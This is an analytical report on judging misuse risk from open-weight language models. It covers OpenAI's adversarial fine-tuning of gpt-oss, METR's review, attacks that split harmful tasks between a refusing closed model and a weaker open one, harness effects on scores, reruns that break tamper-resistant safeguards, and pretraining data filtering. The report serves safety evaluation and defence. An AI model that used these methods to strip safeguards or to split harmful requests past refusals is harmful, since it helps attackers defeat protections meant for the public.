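OpenAI's skill at training is the best-supported part of this estimate. Few groups outside the leading AI companies could match its reinforcement learning, and Wallace and colleagues note that even assembling the biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. A government might do better, but it could also train its own model, so it would gain less from gpt-oss. The assumed budget was also generous. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. An attacker with a seven-figure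 budget might therefore be able to pay for the computing to train a similar model from scratch, and would be held back mainly by a lack of expertise.

OpenAI had less of an advantage in data. Wallace and colleagues call their training sets relatively small and incomplete. The sets included many cryptography puzzles but no examples of real zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. A criminal group or an intelligence agency might have a collection of zero-days but much weaker machine-learning skills. OpenAI tested only its own combination of strengths, not combinations like this one.

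There is less evidence that the methods of 2025 can represent later ones. Wallace and colleagues gave the model only basic tools, and they cite earlier work in which more elaborate harnesses, with one agent assigning tasks to others, improved performance. OpenAI warns that its hacking scores are probably lower bounds because better elicitation could raise them substantially. The software used with gpt-oss will change over the next five years even though the weights will not, and better software might prevent the cyber model's typical mistakes. It would be harder for software to supply knowledge that the model never learned, though an attacker can also connect the model to other models and tools.

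OpenAI chose the two areas based on its framework. It did not try to train the model for AI self-improvement, since gpt-oss was far from the framework's High level there and a little more fine-tuning seemed unlikely to change that. Choosing areas this way is reasonable, but it leaves out any harm the framework doesn't track, and Wallace and colleagues accept that gpt-oss may have effects in areas they did not measure. Coverage was also uneven within the framework, since the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion refers to "Biological and Chemical Risk" but all the tests OpenAI describes under that heading concern biology.

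It is difficult to establish whether the tests track real harm. Most of them use harmless tasks that resemble steps in a dangerous project. The definition of High concerns what a novice could achieve with the model's help, but OpenAI measured the model answering questions by itself. An uplift trial is closer to the definition because it compares people who have access to a model with people who don't. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices who could use several leading models, including o3, were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with only internet search. The trial measured answers instead of laboratory work, and it doesn't isolate o3's contribution. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a model at or slightly below o3's level would be of little use to a novice.

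OpenAI also argued for release on the basis of marginal risk. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The researchers did not fine-tune the other models or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated the worst those models could do and overestimated the risk gpt-oss would add.

The comparison also depended on timing. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main comparison and added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they appeared partway through the work. SecureBio had finished its tests by then, so only OpenAI's staff compared gpt-oss with the two newer models. Because small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, Wallace and colleagues ask developers to consider absolute risk as well. In 2025 they wrote that their results had contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. In the abstract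 of the 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they conclude that the net new harm from the release "is limited".

### The threshold METR could not see

The remaining claim is that o3 itself is below High. OpenAI did not publish the threshold it used, so outsiders cannot work out how far below it o3 was. By July 2025 the company was already treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

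METR (2025), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning method before the release and published its account in October. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had exceeded the expert baselines in all but one of four biology evaluations, the exception being ProtocolQA, so the comparison with o3 depended heavily on that one test of 108 questions. The choice of baseline also matters. On tacit knowledge, every model OpenAI tested beat the 63% baseline and none beat the 80% one. OpenAI's own documents differ on what the 54% baseline for ProtocolQA represents. Wallace and colleagues call it the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while the model card calls it the experts' consensus score.

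OpenAI had asked METR for a narrow review. Reviewers could suggest additional tests or better ways to elicit dangerous abilities, if the suggestions concerned catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. They saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier experiment in which OpenAI had fine-tuned o4-mini in the same way. METR didn't assess gpt-oss's abilities as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release its weights.

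METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Its own count of what OpenAI did is as follows.

| Kind of recommendation | Made | Implemented | Highly urgent and implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | none marked urgent |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |

That makes eight in all, although OpenAI counted nine. Some of the changes were substantial. After METR asked for more robust checks on ProtocolQA, OpenAI corrected errors that had inflated scores in an earlier version of the test, then ran all the models again. At METR's suggestion, it also added the training data with planted mistakes to prepare the model more directly for ProtocolQA, which made the experiment a stronger imitation of an attack.

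Two other reviewers, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, brought the total to 22 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it acted on 11. One recommendation it rejected was to estimate what an attacker could achieve by using closed models for the questions they would answer and gpt-oss for the rest. OpenAI expected to learn little from this, because closed models had already answered nearly all of its harmless stand-in questions. But the recommendation was meant to show what would happen with truly harmful tasks, which closed models are more likely to refuse.

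METR considers one urgent item, a request for clear criteria for High, only partly addressed. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR can therefore vouch for much of the method but not for how OpenAI got from the scores to "below High".

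METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It says these conditions did not alter its conclusions, but that at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. The deleted passage concerned the same question of thresholds.

### Deciding whom to imitate

METR also notes that OpenAI excluded the case of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publishes the result. Someone else could then misuse the improved model without paying for the retraining, as offenders did with hobbyists' versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. METR did not have to consider this case because the start-up would have more resources than the attacker OpenAI had defined.

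The six attributes that Zhang wants developers to specify in advance make it easier to see what OpenAI left out.

| Attribute | OpenAI's simulated attacker |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Strong machine-learning skills, short of what it takes to build a comparable model from nothing |
| Knowledge of the field | Enough to collect specialist data |
| Organisational capacity | No description |
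| Operational infrastructure | Good systems for reinforcement learning |
| Money | A computing budget in the millions of dollars |
| Time | No description |

The missing time limit affects how to read the results. Zhang asks whether five attempts or 100 better represent what an attacker can sustain. OpenAI's choice of 12 for its hacking tests isn't obviously right or wrong, but its description of the attacker doesn't explain the number. An attacker with a copy of the weights and several years could easily make the 367 attempts that Wallace and colleagues estimated.

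OpenAI also simulated a well-funded machine-learning team, while its High threshold in biology concerns novices, meaning people with a basic technical background in the field. Both groups would be involved if a skilled team modified the model and novices then used it. A complete description of this threat should include both and allow for them to be strangers, since the team only has to upload the modified model. Testing the novices would then mean giving them the fine-tuned model and seeing what they could do with it.

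Most developers say less about the attackers they have in mind than OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Zhang examined the safety policies of 12 AI companies as of April 2026. Magic describes a malicious computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing. Others refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining those terms. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attackers in biology or cybersecurity. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer's tests were realistic if it doesn't describe the attackers it has in mind.

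Qi et al. (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, give similar advice based on experiments with safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning. They found that evaluations can easily make these safeguards look more durable than they are, and they recommend that researchers limit their claims to narrowly and clearly defined types of attacker. For gpt-oss, that would mean claiming only that a team with OpenAI's training methods, data and tools did not get the model past o3 on most tests in mid-2025. The evidence supports this claim much more firmly than one about every modified version anyone will ever make.

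### What others have done with gpt-oss

*Is GPT-OSS Good?*, an outside evaluation published in August 2025, soon after the models' release, placed the unmodified versions in the middle of current open models. They were relatively strong at writing code and relatively weak in languages other than English. This fits OpenAI's view that gpt-oss did not greatly advance what was openly available. However, general benchmarks are only weak evidence about dangerous abilities, and the paper did not cover hostile fine-tuning.

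*EdgeRunner 20B*, an anonymous paper from October 2025, gives more direct evidence of what fine-tuning can achieve. It reports that the smaller gpt-oss model, after training on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites, matched GPT-5, a far more capable general model, on military tasks. The researchers created new test sets for this comparison, so other teams would need to repeat it before anyone relied on it. The result also may not carry over to biology or hacking.

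Even so, the result makes it harder to interpret OpenAI's cyber tests, where extra training hardly helped. The EdgeRunner team had a very large, carefully selected dataset on one subject, while Wallace and colleagues had 264 hacking challenges and listed the size and variety of their data as a limitation. Their small gain may therefore reflect the amount of data as well as the limits of gpt-oss. To find out, somebody would have to repeat the cyber experiment with a much larger dataset.

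### A rare kind of test

Despite its gaps, OpenAI's work was the only example of its kind that Casper and colleagues knew of in March 2026. By then, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had been public for three months. According to Zhang, it scored above GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning benchmarks and would have won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. By these measures it was stronger than gpt-oss, so it was more important to run a worst-case test on it.

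DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, have also said very little publicly about which attackers concern them. Zhang observes that the companies that describe attackers in the most detail mainly develop closed models, and so have less need to get their assumptions right before release.

Paskov and colleagues reviewed 37 model families and report that developers largely use evaluations designed for closed models, which do not account for the additional risks of publishing weights. A developer can therefore run many standard tests and still learn nothing about modified versions of its model.

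Cost probably contributes. Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's resources, yet they say they did not have the capacity to fine-tune every comparison model. A smaller company would find it harder to run even one such experiment, and might lack the biologists and security specialists needed to prepare the data. It could pay an outside laboratory to run it or share the cost with other developers, but at present it can also release a model without doing either.

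Government testing may not make up the difference. The Trump administration has set up a voluntary safety review for AI models, but little about it is public. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, including American ones and the Chinese ones that many US companies use.

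## Combined models and added tools: why separate safety results do not add up

OpenAI rejected a reviewer's suggestion to test gpt-oss in combination with closed models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had studied such pairs a year earlier in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They reasoned that many harmful tasks have a difficult part that looks harmless and an easy part that is plainly harmful. A leading closed model can do the difficult part but refuses the easy one. A weaker open-weight model will attempt both but fails at the difficult part.

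### Two models that pass and a pair that fails

In the main experiment, the researchers tried to get models to write working code that contained a deliberate security flaw. They used 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each, for 300 test cases, and GPT-4 judged the results. They paired five open-weight models with three versions of Claude 3, a family of closed models from Anthropic. Claude 3 Opus, the most capable version, never succeeded on its own.

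| Open-weight model | Success alone | Success alone, with the task split into parts | Success with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

The third column is a control in which the same open-weight model did every part of the split task. Splitting the task this way hardly helped, and sometimes made things worse, so the gain came from the second model.

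Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus would each have passed a test that allowed a 5% success rate, but for different reasons. The Claude models nearly always refused, while most of the open-weight models answered and got the code wrong. One could have argued that Llama 2 70B was safe because it lacked the ability and that Opus was safe because of its safeguards, and both arguments would have been correct for each model alone. Neither argument covered the two models used together, because Opus did only the harmless part and nobody had to break its safeguards.

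The effect was uneven, with Mixtral gaining six points from Opus but nothing from Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the three. The Mistral and Mixtral results fit the paper's title less well, since both models succeeded about a quarter of the time on their own.

Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in other tasks. Mixtral's success rate at writing scripts that could be used in hacking rose from 10.8% alone to 21.5% with Opus. In another test, they paired Stable Diffusion 1.5 with OpenAI's closed image model DALL-E 3 to produce nude images of adults in improbable settings. Neither model's success rate exceeded 2% alone, but the pair's reached 30%. The researchers judged these images themselves, without knowing which system had made each one.

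The code results depend on GPT-4's judgement and on questions written by Claude, and no security professionals checked them. The researchers also made only limited attempts to trick the closed models into doing the whole task, so an attacker might sometimes do better with one model and a clever prompt. They did not test whether a pair of models can do more than the stronger one could do alone if it never refused. Even if a pair can't, an open-weight developer has reason to worry, because a model that failed by itself may succeed with help that a closed model doesn't refuse to give.

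### Newer models and mixed results

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to newer models and harder questions. They wanted biology questions that weak models got wrong and safety-trained models refused, but that a capable model could answer if it didn't refuse. Only 50 of the 4,800 candidates they generated met all these conditions.

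GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of these questions correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused to answer. Combining it with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, raised the success rate to 50.6%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 3% to 46%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which refused far less often, scored 77.7% when asked directly and gained only a few points in combination.

The rise from 1.3% overstates the benefit to an attacker, because the questions were multiple-choice and a refusal scores worse than a guess. Brown and colleagues therefore compared the combination with the weak model alone, which scored close to guessing. If each question had four options, guessing would give about 25%, and the combination with GPT-5 would add about 25 points. They also found that splitting lowered scores on harmless questions that the strong model would have answered directly, so the benefit on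 refused questions came from the strong model's answers.

Work from 2026 limits how far these results apply. *Magnet* (2026) reports an average success rate of 37.4% across nine models and two scenarios when the parts of a task went to separate sessions. For some models, splitting the task made no meaningful difference. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) gives further evidence that such attacks work in experiments, but does not show how common they are in real use. Measuring that would require providers' private logs.

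The way models are arranged can also affect safety. In experiments with groups of AI agents, *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) found that dividing a task into roles could lead the agents to complete harmful tasks more often. The effect was small when the agents operated a computer by mouse and keyboard. Standard capability scores did not directly indicate which arrangements were risky, so a developer could not have used them to decide what to test.

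A closed model can make an open-weight model better at hazardous tasks even if the two never run together. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model on a closed model's harmless answers, which narrowed the gap between the two on hazardous chemistry tasks by about 40%.

### Why two passes do not make a third

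Two models that each pass a safety test may still fail it when used together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this with a small example in which a forbidden result requires two capabilities and each of two agents has only one. The agents can therefore reach the result together but not alone.

*Runaway Reaction* (2026) offers a way to count what separate tests miss. It treats an agent's skill as a set of capabilities and considers every order in which the agent could use some or all of them. A skill with two capabilities allows four sequences: each capability alone, and both in either order. Testing two such skills separately therefore covers eight sequences. If their four capabilities are all different, combining the skills gives 64 sequences, 56 of which neither test covered. Most of the new sequences may be harmless, but the separate results cannot show whether they are.

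In this model, if a combination is safe, so are its parts, because the combination can do everything the parts could do alone. This may not hold in real systems, where one part may be a filter that blocks harmful output from another. With open weights, though, the user can leave the filter out.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a proof of a related problem with certifying models one at a time. Suppose A₁ is safe with B₂, and A₂ is safe with B₁, but A₁ and B₁ are dangerous together. A list that approves every model with a safe partner will approve both A₁ and B₁. To prevent the dangerous pairing, the list would have to exclude one of them, even though each is safe with another partner. A single monitor watching all the agents might catch the problem, but the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety system.

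Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. For n models, the numbers of pairs and triples are:

pairs = n(n − 1)/2

triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6

Paskov and colleagues reviewed 37 model families. Choosing one model from each would give 666 possible pairs and 7,770 possible triples. If a user could also switch each of ten tools on or off, each pair would have 1,024 possible setups, or about 682,000 across all pairs.

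A developer releasing a 38th model would only need to test the combinations that include it: 37 pairs and 666 triples. At 300 test cases each, as in the code experiment, that is still 210,900 trials before anyone adds a tool. Testing only pairs would avoid most of these trials, but some failures appear only when three parts are combined. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) describes sets of three updates to an agent's software that together caused a safety violation, although the original system, each single update and each pair were safe.

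### More ability from the same weights

A user can also get more capability from one model without repeating its original training. A better harness can divide a long task into steps and check the model's work. With more computing power during use, the model can reason for longer or make more attempts, and the user can keep the best one. Users can also train adapters, which are add-ons like the files that offenders made for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training a published base model further can add still more capability.

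Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared improvements of this kind by their "compute-equivalent gain". This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the original training computation to get the same improvement on a test:

compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

Here C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model to the same improved score without the added method. If a model trained with 100 units of computation and given a calculator does as well as an unaided model trained with 500, the gain is five.

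In most of the cases reviewed, the gain was greater than five, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The table gives some examples.

| Added method | Gain on selected tests | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computation during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
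| An agent harness that tries and revises code | More than 10 | None | About 80 times as much |
| AlphaCode: 1,000 times as many candidate solutions | More than 100 | None beyond its existing methods | Much higher |
| Orca: training on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

The gains are specific to the tests. Toolformer did not improve significantly at translation, although it had a translation tool. Davidson and colleagues also relied on other researchers' results, which may come from tests chosen to show a method at its best. They calculated a gain of 1.2 million for one mathematics test, and they call some of their estimates implausibly high. A large gain can simply mean that more training does little to improve the score on that test. Developers now build several of these methods into their models, so adding them to a 2026 model wouldn't produce the same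 gains.

For release decisions, they suggest a "safety buffer", which means applying protective measures at a lower level of ability than the one currently considered dangerous. A compute-equivalent gain could help set the buffer's size. If a developer expects later methods to improve performance on a dangerous task as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would, it can ask whether a model trained with that much computation would cross its limit. The estimate would be rough, but the developer would have to state how much improvement it expects after release.

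### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

A September 2026 result shows how much a harness can affect a score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals an AI system has to work out for itself. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published two main scores for the model on the same day: 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that earlier work remains usable.

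The two main scores also came from different reasoning settings, but the gap remains when the settings match. At "high" effort, the scores were 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. At "max" effort, they were 62.7% and 98.6%. Effort mattered much less with Provider Adapter, where every setting scored at least 96.7%. The Provider Adapter run at high effort also cost less than the Standard run, $18,817 compared with $40,705.

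GPT-6 Astra is a closed model, and puzzle games don't measure dangerous ability. The result shows only how much a score can depend on the harness around a model. ARC Prize had good reason to use a plain, common harness when comparing companies, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights also needs to consider more capable harnesses, because users can choose whichever one works best.

OpenAI had already found the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped older parts of the conversation. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

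The company investigated because the low score was surprising for a model that had done well elsewhere. Before a release, a developer hopes for a low score on a test of weapons knowledge or hacking, so it has less reason to suspect its test harness when it gets one. If the weights are public, an outsider may be the first to find settings that produce a higher score.

### Testing with and without the new model

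Most of the possible combinations don't need a separate test if the developer only wants to know the marginal risk of its release. It can find the strongest attack that existing models and tools allow, let testers add the new model, and measure the difference. If S is everything already available and m is the new model, the test estimates:

added success = best(S with m) − best(S)

This is the best answer to the problem of combinations. It doesn't require every combination to be safe, and developers aren't blamed for attacks that people could already carry out equally well without their models. It also detects when a weak model becomes useful in combination with a stronger one, which separate tests miss.

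In the code experiment, the risk a new model appears to add depends on which other models are already available. An attacker with only the two smaller Llama 2 models and the Claude 3 family succeeds 11% of the time using the best pair. Releasing Llama 2 70B would raise the best result to 42.7%, an increase of almost 32 points. But if Mistral 7B were already public, the attacker could reach 49.7% without Llama 2 70B, and releasing it would add nothing to the best result.

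The models that score best alone don't always make the best pair, so a developer could easily leave the most important partner out of its tests. Mistral 7B and Mixtral had almost equal scores alone, but Mistral 7B scored 18 points higher than Mixtral when each was paired with Opus.

Testers will overestimate what the new model adds if they miss a strong attack with existing models, and underestimate it if they miss one that uses the new model. They therefore need to put the same effort into both kinds of attack, including harnesses and fine-tuning. OpenAI did not do this for the models it compared with gpt-oss.

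The test also needs tasks that leave room for improvement. Brown and colleagues found that after a simple prompt trick, most models, including weak ones, scored above 80% on parts of an older misuse test, which left little room to measure what a stronger model added. Their own test is harder but has only 50 questions. With two independent sets of 50 results and success rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points. It falls to about eight points with 300 results per set, and to five with about 770. Using the same questions for both sets can reduce the margin, but detecting a small difference still takes a large test.

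Even if testing reliably shows that an open-weight model gives attackers no higher success rate than a closed one, the model might still add risk. It might let an attacker work unseen, as the offenders who avoided hosted image services wanted to do, or make the same attack cheaper. A developer should therefore compare cost and the chance of detection as well as success.

A good test can determine whether the new model improved on the best attack the testers could find with the models and tools available at the time. The answer can change soon afterwards. Meta published Llama 2 in 2023 and Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, so no test before Llama 2's release could have included the pair that reached 42.7%. More recently, a test that used GPT-5.6 Sol as a partner in July 2026 would have been out of date by September, when GPT-6 Astra was available.

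New models can also make an earlier release matter less, because attackers may have no use for the old model once a stronger open-weight one is public. Jones and colleagues want developers to keep reassessing a model for as long as it is in use, and Tse and colleagues call for new tests after material changes in tools, agent abilities or training methods. After an open-weight release, a bad result can only guide defences and later releases.

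If the combination includes a closed model, its developer can still intervene by looking for related requests from the same user across several sessions, although an attacker who spreads them over different accounts or providers may escape notice. In one experiment by Brown and colleagues, tracking users this way raised a detector's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If every model is open-weight and runs on the attacker's own hardware, no provider receives any requests to check.

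## Deep Ignorance: filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers of open-weight models usually train a finished model to refuse harmful requests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep models from learning dangerous material. They removed texts related to hazardous biology from the training data and trained new models on the rest.

A refusal is weak evidence that a model is safe to release openly, because it shows little about what the model knows. Jain et al. (2023), whom O'Brien and colleagues quote, argue that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact, so a little more training can make them accessible again. OpenAI saw this when it trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. If the model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker must teach it. That takes data, computing power and some expertise,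 and a developer can try to measure how much.

### Tamper-resistant training and its retests

Researchers first tried to make safeguards durable by adding them to finished models. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR. They began by scrambling a model's internal handling of weapons-related text. Then they rehearsed attacks. Their program simulated short bursts of hostile fine-tuning, 64 steps long, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. After each round it changed the starting weights so that the next attack would achieve less. In outline, the training minimised this sum:

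λ₁ × (hazardous ability after a simulated attack) + λ₂ × (damage to general ability)

The two λ values set how much each aim counts. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics that are close to weapons knowledge but fairly harmless in themselves. A model that guesses at random would score about 25%.

| Area | Unprotected model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, average | Fall in general knowledge score |
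|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 12.6 points |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 7.5 points |

Under the same attacks, models with four competing safeguards rose back to 61–66% in biology, so TAR looked like a large improvement. But the post-attack figures are averages over up to 26 attacks, and a real attacker would keep the best result.

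Qi et al. repeated three of the published biology attacks on an updated TAR model, five times each, changing only the random element in the training. In the original tests, two attacks had failed completely and the third had scored about 45%. In the reruns, the best attempt of each attack scored above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. Slightly different settings made the attacks succeed more consistently.

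The format of the test also affected scores. An earlier TAR model scored at chance on the standard version of the biology questions, but above 45% when Qi et al. put the same questions in the model's normal chat format. The updated model no longer had this weakness, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model.

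Qi et al. quote Tamirisa's team as claiming resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. A later version of the TAR paper claims resistance to only hundreds. Qi et al. suggest stating such claims more like the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers can understand and use this rating, even though any safe can eventually be opened. A claim about tamper resistance should likewise specify who attacks, with what tools and for how long.

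The attacker chooses how much training to do. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) covers six defences and varies only the amount of training, keeping the attack's data and objective fixed. The protection eroded as training continued.

### Filtering before training

O'Brien's team at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford searched hundreds of millions of documents for hazardous biology in two stages. They used a language model to compile a list of specialist terms from papers in the WMDP biology collection. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. The team then ran the remaining 8% through a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled examples. Even the most thorough version of this procedure added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

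The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document that contained two or more listed terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in the final one. The "weak filter" model had the same main stage, but for the final stage the team used the classifier to keep some of the documents that the strong filter removed, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%.

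O'Brien's models had the same design and amount of training and differed only in their data, which makes this a better experiment than a company can usually offer. OpenAI had only a different model, o4-mini, to compare with its filtered gpt-oss.

### What the filtered models had not learned

Multiple-choice tests can reward good guessing. On the original WMDP biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also built a harder test of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them.

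| Model | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the harder test, both filtered models fell to about the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice test, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance, and the filtered models kept between half and three-fifths of that lead. O'Brien's team suspects that language models learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which would explain the difference between the two results, but the filter may also have missed some relevant knowledge. Filtering barely changed the models' general ability, whereas TAR damaged it.

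Even the unfiltered model had limited knowledge. The researchers trained it only until it reached 50% on the original WMDP biology questions, while the unprotected model in the TAR experiment scored 70.5%. They also tested only factual recall. A model can fail these questions and still help with other parts of a harmful project, such as planning or interpreting results.

### Ten thousand steps of further training

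The team next tried to teach the filtered models the removed subjects by training them on 305 million tokens of scientific text. "Deep Ignorance" reports that the models substantially resisted these attacks, which ran for up to 10,000 training steps. Safeguards added after training had lasted a few hundred steps at most, so filtering held up for more than ten times as many steps.

Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge either. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology were unchanged after the same amount of training on Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal response to dangerous text, quickly stopped working after the same training. Filtering's resistance to harmless fine-tuning is useful for an open release because most people who fine-tune a model aren't trying to remove its safeguards.

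The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use the missing information if someone supplies it. The researchers prepared 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models then did well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

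O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone with a search tool could read the same passages without the model, so the model may add little. That is a fair reply when the answer is a single fact in one abstract, but it is less convincing when the user needs to find, compare and apply findings from many papers, which a model may do far better than a novice. The missing information could also come from another model. Anyone who argues that filtering leaves a model incapable therefore has to explain what happens when a user connects it to a browser, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss when testing it on biology.

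### What the measured cost means

Filtering changes the argument for a release. A developer that relies on refusals claims that the model will refuse. A developer that relies on filtering can claim that restoring the ability costs at least a certain amount. The second claim is more useful because anyone can compare it with the budget B of the attackers they are worried about. Call the true cost K:

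K(t) = the lowest cost of any method, available at date t, that restores the ability

If B is below K, no model within that attacker's reach has the ability. But tests don't measure K directly. When testers restore the ability for $1,000, they show that K is at most $1,000, and it may be lower because somebody else may find a cheaper method. When they spend $1,000 and fail, they show only that their own methods don't work at that price.

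A failed attack gives a true lower bound on K only if the testers used the cheapest method that exists, repeated it enough times to catch a lucky run, and checked for the ability in a way that would reveal it. The reruns of the TAR attacks show how easily the last two conditions can fail. The testers must also have counted the cost of everything an attacker would need, except what the attacker could get free. Even then, the bound holds only for the date of the test.

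Deep Ignorance does not meet all these conditions, and O'Brien's team doesn't claim it does. The researchers write that other attacks could probably draw more out of their models. Some may not involve training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper, argues that people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal representations instead of training it further, with far fewer resources. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, addresses a narrower problem. It tracks a model's safety and general ability throughout an attack, while older tests compared only the start and the end.

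The budget in Deep Ignorance was also small. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for one of the Deep Ignorance attacks cost about $50, while a forum post titled *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts it at about $200. Both sources assume that 10,000 steps are enough to undo the filter, but O'Brien and colleagues found the models still resistant at that point, so full recovery may cost more. Even so, the 305 million tokens used are only about 0.055% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run several thousand.

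O'Brien's team expects data to be a bigger obstacle than computing. Producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and the team estimates an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good training material. This could be true for knowledge that few people have written down, but it is less certain for the material in this experiment, because the WMDP papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, and an attacker would be paying mainly for the expertise to select them. The team says researchers do not yet understand how the effort put into such a dataset affects the results of training on it.

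Once someone uploads a restored model, K also falls to what it takes to download it. A developer could reasonably use a high K to argue that hobbyists won't restore an ability by themselves, but a high K doesn't rule out a professional doing it for them.

### Evo 2: an exclusion with nothing to compare it with

Some developers of biological models already filter their data. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on genomes, the complete genetic sequences of organisms, instead of text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They wanted the model to be useful for biology in general but poor at working with dangerous viruses.

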